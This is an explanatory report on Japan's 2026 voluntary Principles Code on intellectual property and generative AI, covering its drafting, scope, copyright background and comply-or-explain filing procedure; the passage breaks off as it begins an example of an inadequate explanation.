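# Japan's 2026 Principles Code on Intellectual Property and Generative AI: What It Asks and How Compliance Works

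## What the code is and how it came about

Japan's Principles Code on intellectual property and generative AI ("the code") is a voluntary code of conduct that the Japanese government adopted on 25 August 2026. It covers "AI businesses", its term for both those who build generative AI systems (AI that can produce text, images, computer programs and similar content) and those who offer services containing such systems to the public. The Cabinet Office's Intellectual Property Strategy Promotion Office ("the Secretariat") wrote the code, and a government study group of academics, lawyers and company executives ("the expert panel") discussed and approved the drafts. The Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters, the government body in charge of intellectual property policy, then published the code, according to *Current Awareness Portal* (2026), the National Diet Library's news service.

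The code has three principles. Under Principle 1, an AI business publishes an outline of its models, training data and accountability arrangements, along with the measures it takes to protect intellectual property. Under Principles 2 and 3, it answers questions about whether a particular URL is in its training data. Principle 2 covers questions from rights holders (people or companies that own copyright or another intellectual property right in a work) who are in legal proceedings or preparing for them. Principle 3 covers questions from users whose AI output resembles existing content at that URL.

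The code has no legal force. A company may accept it but decline to follow one of its principles, as long as the company publishes its reasons. The drafters took this method, called "comply or explain", from corporate governance, where Japan's Stewardship Code for institutional investors works the same way.

### Why creators cannot see what a model learned from

To train a generative model, developers first collect an enormous number of examples. They use crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and copy their content. They also buy private datasets, download public ones and generate synthetic data with other models. With text, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the word the writer used slightly more likely next time. Many image models learn in a similar way, by removing random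 noise that the program has added to pictures. After billions of these adjustments, the parameters hold patterns of language or visual form, and the developer can distribute them without the examples.

An illustrator who suspects that a developer used their drawings has little way to check. Web servers log visits, and the log normally includes the crawler's name, called its user agent. But someone who posts on another company's platform never sees those logs, and the developer may have got the drawings from a dataset that a third party compiled from copies elsewhere. Website operators cannot reliably work out who has taken which data either. During the government's consultation on the code, one respondent objected to publishing crawler names because that would let operators do so (Cabinet Office, *Main Opinions Submitted in the Public Comment*, 2026).

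The output is weak evidence too. Models memorise some material, especially material that recurs often in the data, but most works leave no recognisable trace in the output. Resemblance can also arise by chance. Another respondent pointed out that users often build up an AI image over many prompts and adjustments, so a likeness to something online does not by itself rule out independent creation.

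Another objection in the Cabinet Office's digest, central to Principles 2 and 3, is that the model does not store the original data, so tracing an output back to a single URL is meaningless and technically very hard. This is broadly right about models, but the two principles concern the developer's records of what it collected. A developer that kept a list of crawled domains can search the list without touching the model. The difficulty is for developers that kept no such list, and some respondents wanted the text to confirm that "unknown" is an acceptable answer where logs do not exist or would cost a great deal to check. Others welcomed checking a URL or domain because it would narrow the gap between what developers know and what creators know.

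### The copyright law underneath

Japanese copyright law has specific exceptions rather than a general defence like American fair use. The most important one for AI training is Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which lets anyone use a work "in any way" without the owner's permission, so long as the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it, or to let someone else enjoy them. Copying a million novels so that a program can compute which words tend to follow which does not count as enjoyment. According to the law firm Abe, Ikubo & Katayama in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the exception applies to commercial developers as well as researchers, and a developer may rely on it even without lawful access to the copy. Unlike in the European Union, owners cannot opt out.

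The exception does not apply when a developer uses works for enjoyment as well as analysis, for example by giving an existing model extra training on particular works so that it will reproduce their creative expression. A proviso also excludes any use that would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", which depends on the type of work, its purpose and how the developer uses it. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, gives the example of a database that its owner sells for data analysis. A developer who copies it without paying takes away the owner's market. How the proviso applies beyond such cases is partly unsettled. The Chambers guide says pending lawsuits should help clarify this. The Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper group has sued the AI search company Perplexity, and the Asahi Shimbun and the Nikkei have sued it jointly. The guide also says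 that a developer who knowingly collects data from a pirate site runs a higher risk of liability if the finished model later produces infringing content.

Copying a work to train a model is therefore usually lawful. Knowing that a developer copied the work becomes valuable to its creator when somebody generates an output that looks like it.

An output infringes copyright only if there is both similarity and reliance. Similarity means that people can directly perceive the creative expression of the earlier work in the later one; a shared style or idea is not enough. Reliance means that the maker of the later work drew on the earlier one rather than creating the later one independently. To show reliance by a human copyist, the copyright owner typically shows that the copyist knew the work or had every opportunity to see it. This approach may not work with generative AI, because the user may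 never have seen a picture that the model was trained on. In its *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*, the Agency for Cultural Affairs takes the view that a court would normally presume reliance in that situation. Whether a picture was in the training data can therefore decide a case, but before the code appeared, outsiders had no standard way to ask except through court procedures.

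Some respondents to the consultation doubted that users need the same information. They argued that a user who notices a strong similarity will not publish the output, and so has no reason to investigate reliance. That is probably true of casual users, but a games studio that has already built the artwork into a product has more to lose by withdrawing it.

### The AI Promotion Act of 2025

The code's opening sentence cites a second law, the act to promote AI research, development and use ("the AI Promotion Act"), which parliament passed in May 2025. It is a framework statute and, according to the Chambers guide, contains no rules on intellectual property. In *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policy*, Kiuchi (2025) explained the thinking behind the act as minister for science and technology policy. The stated aim was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and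 use AI. In the slides, Kiuchi listed copyright infringement among the risks, along with cyberattacks, disinformation and the effect on jobs. Kiuchi outlined a mild response: national guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process (a voluntary international framework that began under Japan's G7 presidency), cooperation from companies, and government investigations followed by guidance and advice.

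The code's relationship to this statute is less clear than its opening sentence suggests. The drafters wrote that the code draws on the "spirit" of the Act but cited no article. In its consultation response, the Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business federation, asked the government to name the provision on which the code rests. Panel member Okumura had already suggested two in December 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era (10th Meeting)* (2025). Okumura read Article 3(4) as setting out the basic principle that AI should not infringe copyright and other rights, and Article 7 as expecting businesses to act accordingly. Both articles are very abstract, so the code illustrates what a company might do under a law that has no sanctions.

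This reading is sensible, but it is one panel member's view. The Cabinet Office's Japanese draft of August 2026 still referred only to the Act's spirit. Ignoring the code does not in itself breach the Act, although *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the government now plans to add penalties to the Act.

### From study group to adopted code

The expert panel first met in October 2023. Its interim report favoured licensing contracts between rights holders and AI developers. So far, according to the Chambers guide, few licences for training content are publicly known and there is no established market practice. The panel resumed in October 2025 and began considering a voluntary guideline on transparency.

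The Secretariat put a first draft before it on 12 December 2025. That draft covered "AI" in general, but the Secretariat narrowed the title and definitions to generative AI in the consultation version released two weeks later. Both versions cited the European Union's AI Act as a model for measures on transparency and copyright, and the Stewardship Code as a model for the "comply or explain" approach.

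According to the December minutes, the panel mostly liked the draft's content but worried about who would follow it. Fukui pointed out that companies sign up to the European code of practice because it is backed by heavy fines. Fukui argued that without similar penalties, Japanese firms would comply out of habit while the large foreign platforms would not, leaving the domestic firms worse off. Fukui wanted at least some legal duties on transparency and on respect for robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers which pages they may visit. Takenaka shared the concern but opposed this solution, arguing that Japan's market is shrinking and that its manufacturers could lose their partnerships with American AI companies if rules on development were strict. Yosuke Okada, speaking from an AI business's perspective, said that following the draft as written would be very hard. The lawyer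 Atsushi Okada thought the code would be useful even if many companies ignored it, because a public record of who complied, who explained why they had not, and who did neither would be evidence for any later legislation.

The public consultation ran from 26 December 2025 to 26 January 2026 and drew 2,161 comments, with 99 companies and associations among the respondents. The total includes repeat submissions by the same person or organisation, so the number of respondents is smaller. The Cabinet Office's digest lists the opinions without names or tallies, so it shows the range of views but not how many respondents held each one. Some respondents wanted penalties, or a ban on offering a service until the company had adequately explained why it declined a principle. Some described creators closing social media accounts and deleting their work to keep it out of training data. Others argued that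 a public list of participating companies amounts to compulsion in practice, that the burden would deter start-ups, and that foreign companies might keep their best services out of Japan.

The panel then heard from the newspaper association, a body that fights piracy of Japanese content abroad, the Business Software Alliance and the Japan Intellectual Property Association on 21 April 2026 (Cabinet Office, minutes of the 11th meeting, 2026). On 23 April it heard from book and magazine publishers, commercial broadcasters, the record industry, the electronics industry association and the signatories of a joint opinion on the draft (Cabinet Office, minutes of the 12th meeting, 2026).

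When the Secretariat brought back a revised text on 18 August, most of the changes favoured AI businesses. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the 13th meeting (2026) go through them one by one:

- The reference to the EU AI Act had gone. Respondents had compared the two texts in various ways, and the Secretariat wanted to avoid the impression that a piece of soft law resembled a binding statute.
- A new passage stated that the code is not legally binding and does not force companies to reveal trade secrets or information on safety and security.
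- The definitions now left out pure research and several kinds of closed or specialised system.
- A new sentence urged people not to criticise a company at once merely because it had left out some of the items under Principle 1.

However, the Secretariat deleted the earlier drafts' exception for open-source software after both businesses and rights holders questioned it.

Yosuke Okada, who had been very critical in December, now said the text was easier to comply with than earlier versions. Atsushi Okada still doubted that companies would volunteer information to someone about to sue them, and asked the government to review the code often. The Secretariat agreed to keep it under review and did not rule out legislation if experience showed a need. No member present at the hour-long meeting objected to the text, and the panel left the final corrections to its chair. Five members were absent,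 including Fukui. Jiji Press' *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* reported that the panel broadly approved the code, amid growing concern about training on texts and images without consent. The code was adopted a week later, on 25 August.

### Two aims

The government says the code aims to promote progress in generative AI technology and to protect intellectual property properly. Together, these aims are meant to give rights holders and users a safe and secure environment. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* reported both aims on the day the code was adopted.

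Minister Onoda, who is responsible for intellectual property strategy, had set out the wider policy on 12 June, when presenting the government's annual intellectual property plan. According to the Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters (2026) record of that meeting, the minister said that generative AI is transforming industry and the labour market, and described content as a core industry with an overseas market of more than 6 trillion yen. Onoda named intellectual property protection suited to the age of generative AI as one direction of policy. These remarks predate the code's adoption and concern the plan as a whole, but they explain why the government wants to protect creators as well as promote AI, since it counts on both industries for growth.

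At the August meeting, Nakahara, the head of the Secretariat, told the panel that the ultimate goal was a virtuous cycle between the growth of AI businesses and new creative work by rights holders. Both sectors are among the Takaichi government's 17 priority fields. It is less clear how the cycle would start, because nothing in the code obliges a developer to pay for training data. Any benefit to creators has to come indirectly, through licences or settlements that better information makes possible.

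### The Japanese text and its translation

Only the Japanese text is official. Each page of the English version carries a notice that the translation is provisional and that the Cabinet Office is not responsible for its content. The notice is worth heeding, since even the English title, *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, repeats "Protection" by mistake. The English consultation draft called the same document a "Principle-Code".

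Other errors in the English change the meaning. Principle 1 begins with "Generative AI service providers", which seems to exclude developers, but the Japanese draft of 18 August uses the collective term for developers and providers there. In Principle 2, the English describes what happens if "the requesting party" is an AI business that cannot supply the information. In the Japanese, this is the party that receives the request, and a provider that cannot answer gives the name of the company that developed the model. A rights holder who relied on the English alone could miss this step, which is often the only route to the company that holds the data.

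## Which companies and services the code covers

The government expects every company within the code's scope to accept it publicly. The code has no procedure for deciding who is in scope, so each company has to apply the definitions to itself. In *Generative AI Intellectual Property Principles Code*, a set of seminar slides on the 18 August draft, Masayuki Watanabe (2026), a lawyer at the Miyake law firm, advises companies to do this separately for every AI product and feature.

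The code applies regardless of size, legal form or profit motive. Its definition of a developer includes both corporations and individuals, whatever their purpose. The consultation draft of December 2025 listed the treatment of start-ups among the points still to be considered, but the code sets no minimum turnover or number of employees.

### Six questions

The definitions, exclusions and examples take up more than three pages of the code. They amount to six questions:

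1. Can the system generate text, images, computer programs or other content? If not, it is out of scope.
2. Does the company offer the system, or a service containing it, to the public? If not, the company is out of scope.
3. Is the company only a contractor that does part of the work for another AI business? If so, it is normally out of scope.
4. Did the builder adapt the system using one organisation's data alone, for use only by that organisation and a limited circle that it designates? If so, the company is out of scope.
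5. Does the system serve one particular industry, with an extremely low risk of producing anything that infringes other people's rights? If so, the company is out of scope.
6. Is the company based abroad? If so, it is in scope only if it offers the system or service to Japan.

The first question is rarely difficult. Generative AI includes chatbots but not spam filters that only sort messages. Most of the uncertainty comes from the second, fourth and fifth questions.

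### Developers, providers and the public

Under the code, a generative AI developer is anyone who builds a generative AI system and has in substance provided it to the public. A generative AI provider is anyone who has offered the public a service that builds such a system into an application, a product, an existing system or a business process. A company that trains a model and runs its own chatbot on it is both, while a company that only puts someone else's model into its own app is a provider.

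Both definitions depend on the word "public". In the Japanese draft of 18 August, it means unspecified persons or *many* specified ones. Giving a tool to five named people is therefore not provision to the public, but opening it to anyone who registers is, even if only five people do. It is unclear whether a service for a few dozen named members counts, because the drafters did not specify a number for "many". The Cabinet Office's English version instead explains "public" as "unspecified individuals or specific groups", which would include a tool for five named colleagues.

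The code does not cover a research laboratory that trains a model and releases nothing. The drafters added a sentence on this in August, although the earlier definition already required making the model available to the public. If the laboratory later puts the model online for anyone to use, it becomes a developer under the code.

On the most natural reading, the code also covers an individual who trains an image model at home and posts it for free download. This is arguable when the person releases only the file of parameters, as often happens, without an application to run it. In the December draft, a "system" expressly included the model itself, and providing any part of a system to the public was enough to be covered. The final text drops both phrases, so someone who posts only parameters could claim to have released a component and not a system. The words "in substance" weigh against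 that claim, since anyone with suitable software can use the file to make pictures.

The code doesn't cover a contractor that a developer hires for only part of the development work, such as collecting or buying data, preparing it, or training and checking the model. It also doesn't cover a contractor that an AI business hires to help provide a service, such as by testing the system, connecting it to other software or supporting its users. In both situations the client remains responsible under the code, so creators can still ask the client for information. The client may have to get the answer from the contractor if the contractor collected the data and kept the only record of where it came from.

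Both exclusions apply only "in principle". The code still covers a contractor that has in substance provided the system or service to the public itself. Watanabe says this could happen when a contractor offers the service under its own name, and that contracts should make clear whether the contractor is delivering work to a client or running a service.

### Systems built on one organisation's data

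The drafters explain the exclusion for closed systems with three imaginary companies. Company A offers a general-purpose generative AI system to the public. Company B licenses it and uses company C's data about itself to turn it into a system for C's internal work. B is out of scope as long as the new system generates content based only on C's data. C is also out of scope if it offers the system only to its own customers, for instance as a chatbot. A is still in scope because it serves the public.

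The same exclusion applies to corporate groups and other organisations that pool their data, if the members who supplied the data have agreed to its use. Watanabe recommends that group companies put this permission in writing.

The English version is confusing here too. It describes a company that develops systems "using only their own data", which suggests that the builder must own the data. In the Japanese, the data belongs to the organisation that will receive the system. B, the drafters' own example of a company that passes the test, would fail it on the English wording.

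The condition that the system generate content based only on C's data is harder to interpret. Many company chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the company's documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model still writes the answer, using patterns it learned from A's training data. Watanabe therefore warns companies to examine this condition carefully where the underlying model contributes to the answers. But if the condition ruled out every contribution from the underlying model, the exclusion would never apply to B, which by definition starts from A's general-purpose system. The drafters more likely meant that the system should take the substance of its answers from C's material. Under that reading, a chatbot that explains C's warranty terms would meet the condition, but not if it also writes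 short stories on request.

The customer chatbot raises another difficulty, because a chatbot on a company's website usually answers anyone who visits. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, pointed out in its *Opinion on the Revised Draft* of 20 August that a city's chatbot may also serve people thinking of moving there, and a hospital's may serve patients' relatives and visitors. The operator cannot name these people in advance, but they belong to limited categories, and the association saw no reason to think they increase the risk of infringement. It asked the drafters to extend the example to prospective customers and similar groups, and to state that B, as well as C, is out of scope in this situation.

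The drafters adopted neither change, so the example in the final English text is still limited to C's customers and names only C. A chatbot behind a customer login is therefore safe, but one on an open home page may not be. B's position is also uncertain once C offers the system to its customers, although it would be odd to treat B as serving the public through a chatbot when C is not treated that way.

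On 18 August, panel member Atsushi Okada questioned the logic of the whole exclusion, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. He could not tell whether "limited circle" was an interpretation of the word "public" or a separate exception made for policy reasons. If it is an interpretation, a limited circle should mean a small number of specified people, but C may have a million customers, and the example sets no maximum. Okada concluded that the phrase seemed to mean something else, which readers could not easily work out. The Secretariat promised an FAQ and addressed his other points, but did not explain the phrase.

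Treating it as a policy exception fits the example better. A company with a million customers serves many specified people, so it provides its chatbot to the public as the definition is ordinarily read. The drafters seem to have exempted the chatbot because its answers come from the company's own material. If so, the source of the data matters more than the size of the audience, although the audience must still be limited in some way.

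### Tools for one industry

A company that sells an AI tool to a single industry is usually in scope. In the drafters' example, company D offers a general-purpose system to the public. Company E licenses it, adapts it for industry X and supplies the result to companies F, G and H in that industry. The Japanese draft states that E is an AI business, but the English version omits this conclusion.

The Secretariat explained on 18 August that supplying an industry can amount to supplying the public. E's position makes sense if other companies in the industry could also buy the tool, even though three customers hardly seem to be "many" people.

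E has to apply the principles only to what it added to D's system. Watanabe's examples are additional training data, the documents that the tool searches, and output filters. This limit is practical because E may know nothing about how D trained the original model. The drafters assume that D will follow the principles for the underlying system, but D is free not to. If D ignores the code, a creator will learn nothing about the data behind most of the tool's abilities, even if E complies fully.

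This limit appears only in the example about industry tools. A company that builds a general consumer app on a licensed model has the same difficulty but no equivalent sentence to rely on. Watanabe's flowchart treats the limit as one that any AI business might be able to use, which is reasonable. Under Principles 2 and 3, the app company can at least name the model's developer.

Industry tools are out of scope if the risk that they will generate infringing content is extremely low. The drafters' first example is a system whose output is almost always either content in which nobody can directly perceive the creative expression of an existing work, or merely statistics, inferences and other information that helps people make decisions. Their second is a tool made only for companies I, J, K and L, which are all in the same industry. It must be built only on those companies' data and generate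 content based only on that data. Company E's tool is different because E sells a general-purpose system with additions, and the general-purpose part may have learned from anybody's work.

Watanabe thinks that credit scoring, fault detection and demand forecasting fit this exception well because their output is a number or a category. Many such systems are not generative AI, so they do not need the exception. It matters more for companies that use a generative model to produce figures or instructions. Watanabe doubts that the exception covers business tools that generate text, images or computer code, and advises caution even when a tool produces expressive output only occasionally.

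Industrial robots were one of the main reasons for the exception. For example, a company might sell car factories a robot whose control system uses a generative model to produce movement instructions. The company would be out of scope because the system serves one industry and nobody could recognise a novel or a drawing in its instructions, even though those instructions might count as "other content" and the factories as the public.

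A general-purpose household robot might work in exactly the same way, but its maker cannot use the exception as the code is worded, because the robot does not serve one industry.

Three panel members asked about this on 18 August. Atsushi Okada could not see why a low risk of infringement should matter only in tools for a particular industry. The Secretariat answered that it had based the examples on needs it had heard about, and that removing the limit might reduce protection more than necessary. Ueno then asked whether a company serving a wider market would be in scope even if it had taken measures to prevent infringing output. The Secretariat first answered "no", but then said that the condition about a particular industry applied to the whole passage, which implies "yes".

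Tamura proposed a smaller change: moving the examples about unrecognisable and statistical output out of the industry heading so that they would apply to any system. The Secretariat said the text fits current work because developers currently build robots and similar "physical AI" for particular industries. It also feared that companies would use a wider exception to avoid the code. Tamura replied that more general systems would be desirable for innovation and that the drafters could allow for them now. The Secretariat said it would keep the point in mind for later revisions, and Tamura stopped pressing it but did not change position. The final English text keeps the exception under the industry heading.

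Tamura's proposal would have exempted the household robot but not chatbots or image generators, which produce expressive content all the time. Developers of large chatbots therefore could not have used it to leave the code by saying that their filters make infringing output extremely rare. The fear of such evasion is understandable, since creators have most reason to ask about those models.

### Services from abroad

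The code covers a foreign AI business, even one with no head office in Japan, if it offers its system or service to Japan, which includes cases where Japanese nationals can use it. A chatbot that an American company runs from California is in scope if people in Japan can open it in a browser. Watanabe considers this wording very broad, with no need for a Japanese subsidiary or a Japanese-language interface, and names Google and OpenAI as examples of companies it covers. The drafters presumably had users in Japan in mind, although the literal wording would also cover a service available only in France, because Japanese nationals live there.

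The panel was already worried on 17 November 2025, before there was a draft, that large foreign platforms would ignore the code, according to the official summary of the panel's ninth meeting (2025). The definition prevents a large foreign developer from arguing that the code was never meant for it, but cannot make the developer sign up.

### How the scope narrowed

The consultation draft covered only generative AI, but its definitions were much wider than the final ones. Someone who tested a system, connected it to other software or supported its users could count as a provider if they also offered a service to the public. The draft's only exclusion was for systems built with the data of a single company or person and supplied only to them. It had no separate exclusion for contractors, corporate groups, customer chatbots or low-risk industry tools.

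Many respondents asked for a narrower scope. The Cabinet Office's digest reports their requests without naming them, and the final text includes some of the changes they sought, often with conditions.

| Request in the consultation | Result in the final text |
|---|---|
| Leave out systems for a single business customer | Out of scope if the builder adapted the system using only that customer's data |
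| Clarify the position of use within a corporate group | Out of scope if the system uses only the group's data, with the members' permission |
| Leave out systems whose output is only the result of business processing | Out of scope only for low-risk tools that serve one industry |
| Let companies that build on another company's model disclose only their own additions | Granted in the example about industry tools |
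| Leave out closed use, such as in a customer's home | No specific exclusion |
| Leave out companies that only use other companies' models | Not granted |
| Start with companies whose main business is developing and supplying foundation models | Not granted |

Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other companies adapt for their own products. Limiting the code to their developers would have made it simpler, but it would have reached few Japanese companies. At the November meeting, a panel member noted that foundation model developers are quite a small group, and that very few Japanese companies supply the kind of model that European law covers. The limit would also have excluded companies that train an existing model further on particular artists' work, even though Japan's copyright exception may not protect that kind of training.

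Takenaka pushed harder than any other panel member to exclude physical AI. On 18 August, Takenaka said the greatest worry had been that the code would cover data for such systems, where the risk of copyright infringement is low. Takenaka said the electronics industry association JEITA and the Japan Intellectual Property Association had been very concerned about the same point in the consultation. Takenaka welcomed the new definitions and was content to settle the remaining questions in practice. Atsushi Okada found the wider exclusions hard to follow but agreed that they would reassure AI businesses.

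The Business Software Alliance also welcomed the change. It said the drafters had moved from covering business activity in general to focusing on situations where a risk to intellectual property could arise, and it counted this as one of its recommendations that they had taken up. It still wanted Principles 2 and 3 deleted.

Creators probably lost less from the narrowing than you would expect from the number of new exclusions. Many of the excluded systems are adaptations of a general-purpose model, and the code still covers the company that offers that model to the public. Creators who suspect that a model was trained on their drawings mainly need answers from that company. If it does not accept the code, they lose more, because they now have fewer other businesses to ask.

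### The open-source exception

One change went in the opposite direction and concerned an exception in the consultation draft. The exception covered AI businesses that train or further train models and use open-source software, which anyone may use and modify under a public licence. The drafters reasoned that, because other people had made the software, such a business might be unable to disclose some items or even explain their absence. For those items, it could instead state that it used open-source software and give details of the licence.

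Some respondents objected that the exception would let a company take an open-source model, train it further on data it had collected itself, and avoid questions about that data by writing "open source". Others, speaking for businesses, said the exception was too limited to reduce their work much. The Secretariat deleted the whole passage.

A start-up that trains an open model further on its own collection of pictures and offers the result to the public is in scope like any other developer. It can describe the pictures and, for the original training data, explain that the model's publisher has never disclosed what it used. This takes more work than citing a licence, but it shows readers which gaps come from the original publisher and which from the start-up.

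One respondent asked how Principles 2 and 3 apply when a company further trains a model whose parameters anyone can download. The drafters did not add a rule for this case. The company can search its own data for a URL, but it may be unable to check the data used to train the original model. It is unclear whether the provision for naming the model's developer helps, because the drafters wrote it for providers and the company is itself a developer.

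## How a company accepts the code, and what counts as an explanation

Under "comply or explain", a company may decline any principle it considers inappropriate in its circumstances, but it must explain its reasons thoroughly and in a way that users and rights holders can understand.

An explanation can cover a single detail or a whole principle. A company might publish most of the items under Principle 1 and give a reason for one gap, or explain why it answers no questions under Principles 2 and 3. The code's declaration covers every principle, and a company that won't carry one out explains why instead of leaving it out of the declaration. Jiji Press, however, reported that businesses could accept all or part of the code. The drafters also suggest that companies describe what they do under the principles they follow, since creators learn little from "we comply" alone.

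A company that does not accept the code files nothing, and no form exists for explaining that decision. Its absence from the public list could mean that it refused, has not decided yet, or considers itself out of scope.

### From declaration to public list

The Secretariat opened filing on 26 October 2026, two months after the government adopted the code. Five businesses filed that day, including Google, according to Akinai (2026), in *Five Companies File on First Day of Generative AI IP Code*. The procedure has five steps:

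1. The company decides to accept the code. There is no deadline.
2. On its corporate website, or another site that does the same job, it publishes a declaration that it accepts each principle, an account of what it does under each one, and its reasons for anything it does not do.
3. It emails a form to the Secretariat.
4. The Secretariat confirms that the company is really in business and that the material is at the web address on the form. It then adds the company to a public list, with a link.
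5. The company reviews and updates its entries, as a rule every year, and announces any changes.

The Cabinet Office's filing form is one page long. It has fields for:

- the name of the business;
- the name of its representative;
- the name and position of the person handling the acceptance;
- that person's telephone number and email address;
- the address of the web page, or of every page if the company has spread the material over several sites.

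The Secretariat publishes only the company's name and web addresses from the form. The explanations stay on the company's site, where the company can edit them at any time. It should announce updates, but the code has no provision for keeping earlier versions online.

According to Akinai, a company that has difficulty publishing on its own site can send its documents to the Cabinet Office, which will host them. This helps individuals and very small developers, whom the code also covers. Some explanations may therefore appear on a government website even though no official has assessed them.

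Businesses disliked the yearly review, among other points. In its January comments, the Japan Association of New Economy argued that continuous publication and yearly reviews would be excessive for a service such as a temporary advertising website where visitors upload a photograph of themselves and get an AI image back. It also wanted listed companies to be able to use their existing corporate governance and securities reports instead of a new format. The final procedure does not exempt short-lived services or let listed companies substitute those reports. The Secretariat did add "as a rule" to the wording on yearly reviews, and told the panel on 18 August that it had done so because the code is not binding.

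### What the Secretariat does not check

The Secretariat does not review what companies write. Its checks before listing would catch a nonexistent company or a broken link, but not a false statement, a missing item or an explanation that falls short of the code's standards. It does not answer enquiries from third parties, so an illustrator who thinks a listed company has given a false reason cannot ask it for a ruling. Nor is a place on the list a certificate that a business can rely on when choosing an AI supplier.

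According to the Cabinet Office digest, some respondents to the consultation asked for a way to deal with false declarations, such as checking the history of corrections, and for a comparable, machine-readable format. Neither the code nor the form contains a procedure for dealing with false declarations or for removing a company whose page is out of date.

On 18 August the Secretariat told the panel that its list of disclosure examples would serve as the "reference forms" promised in the code for comply or explain. The list gives sample entries for the items in Principle 1. Companies can copy its structure but do not have to, so readers comparing two companies may find their disclosures organised differently. The Japan Association of New Economy had opposed an official template, arguing that it would become the minimum standard in practice, even for items where an outline should be enough.

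The association also took the absence of review to mean that the government would accept each company's reasonable judgement about how much detail to publish. Officials probably will not object, but the code does not guarantee this, and creators, customers and journalists can still disagree with a company's choice.

The code contains standards for explanations that readers can hold companies to. These standards are more detailed in the final text than in the consultation draft. Sekiguchi (2026), in *Japan's AI code puts 'explain' to the test*, wrote that the final version put "more substance" around what it means to explain. Watanabe tells companies to think less about whether a practice is lawful and more about what they could say about it if a customer, a rights holder or a user asked.

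### When an answer is technically impossible

In August, the Secretariat added a sentence to both Principle 2 and Principle 3. Under it, if an AI business states, "with the necessary grounds", that giving the information is technically impossible, that statement counts as an explanation.

The code does not define what grounds an explanation needs, but simply saying that an answer is impossible is clearly not enough. A developer might instead say that it deleted its crawling records after training and bought the rest of its data from a supplier that provided no URLs, which would let a reader see what is missing and why.

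A developer is less convincing if it says only that its model does not store the original data, because the question is about the developer's collection records. However, the new sentence is lenient towards companies, because it does not require anyone else to accept their grounds, and the Secretariat will not test them.

### Trade secrets, safety and security

The drafters stated in the general part, and again under each principle, that the code does not force companies to disclose trade secrets or information about safety and security. At the August meeting, Takenaka welcomed the clearer treatment of trade secrets, and two days later the Business Software Alliance called the statement a positive improvement.

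Under Principle 1, a company that relies on this protection still has to give a reason for each item it leaves out. Under Principles 2 and 3, the drafters expect it to consider the request sincerely and consult before refusing, even where part of the answer may be a trade secret.

At the August meeting, Yosuke Okada, founder of the AI company ABEJA, one of the first five businesses to file, asked whether disclosure counts as "technically" difficult if it would make a company lose its technical lead over competitors. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the Secretariat replied that this sounded more like a trade secret. Okada then asked whether a trade secret could be the "necessary grounds" for saying that disclosure was technically impossible. The Secretariat said no, and that the company should instead explain that it is withholding the information because it is sensitive. Okada thought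 the interpretation of the text was still debatable, but was satisfied that the company would have given a valid explanation either way.

The distinction matters more to a creator than it did to Okada. A company that pleads technical impossibility is claiming that it cannot find the answer, while one that pleads a trade secret may well have the answer and be withholding it. The code notes that parties to a lawsuit can also put questions to each other or ask the court to order the production of documents, and someone deciding whether to do that would want to know whether the company is likely to have the answer.

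The code does not define a trade secret, so it is unclear how much the protection covers. The Japan Association of New Economy argued that the URLs a company crawls and the details of its datasets are core know-how, since they show how the company chooses and ranks its sources. If every URL is a trade secret, a company can accept Principles 2 and 3 without ever answering a question. The association's argument is strong for a complete list of sources but weaker for a yes or no about a single page that the person asking already knows, although a competitor could build a partial list by asking many times.

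The association argued on security grounds that a detailed account of the measures against infringing output could help people get around them. That is a good reason to leave out a filter's exact settings, but not to hide that the filter exists.

### Cost

Small companies have less money to spend on tracing data. On 18 August, Kiyoshi Shin, a panel member and head of AI Frog Interactive, spoke from the standpoint of start-ups and asked how far a small business could rely on a lack of funds, and how much its size would affect what others expected of it.

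The Secretariat answered that technical impossibility is the only ground in the new sentence, and that it would be hard to accept cost alone as an explanation. Businesses have to respect many social norms, including intellectual property, and the Secretariat thought a proper business model should earn enough to cover the cost of doing so. It distinguished cost alone from an extreme case in which the necessary technology is so expensive that only a few companies can get it, which might make access practically impossible for the rest. It left each company to judge its own situation.

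Shin then asked whether the hope was that an ecosystem would develop around the code. The Secretariat agreed that this was part of the aim and added that dialogue between the parties should come first. It announced no support for small companies in the meantime.

This answer is in the minutes, but the code itself does not rule out cost as a reason. A start-up that gives cost as its only reason will still be listed, because the Secretariat does not review reasons, though the code's drafters would consider the explanation weak.

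A company may still consider cost when it decides on a policy for answering requests. Principles 2 and 3 cover only information that the company can easily access and check, so it does not have to reconstruct old records at great expense. A small company that cannot yet afford to answer questions can use its size to justify starting later.

### "We have no system for this"

Under Principles 2 and 3, a company that has not set up a way to handle requests cannot just say so. It should also say when it expects to have one, taking into account factors such as its size. Watanabe lists this among five points he wants legal and compliance departments to understand before they read the details. The English version of Principle 3 refers to "Principle 2" in this passage, but Akinai says the requirement applies to both.

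A two-person company might write that it will start answering requests in October 2027, once it has indexed its training records. The code sets no latest date, so another company could write 2035. Each company can report a delay at the yearly review, and readers who noted the original date can see whether the company has postponed it.

The requirement overlaps awkwardly with the sentence on technical impossibility. A company that has no tool for searching its data could say that it has no system yet, in which case it should give a date, or that it is technically unable to answer, in which case it gives grounds but no date. The code does not expressly say where the line falls, but the more natural reading is that a company should give a date if it could build the tool with ordinary effort, and claim impossibility only if the information no longer exists or nobody can recover it.

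### Contracts and terms of service

If a company's contracts or terms of service override or limit what the code asks for, the company also has to explain why it has those terms and why it applies them. Without this requirement, a company could accept Principle 3, write into its terms of service that it never discusses training data, and cite those terms whenever a user asks.

Even after signing up, a company owes a further explanation if it has declared that it will carry out a principle but does almost nothing in practice, for example because its terms restrict what it discloses.

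### One gap, explained badly and well

Suppose a start-up offers an image generator built on a model it licenses from another company. Under Principle 1, it should outline its licences with third parties for developing its model, but the start-up does not want to name the supplier.

An inadequate explanation would be:

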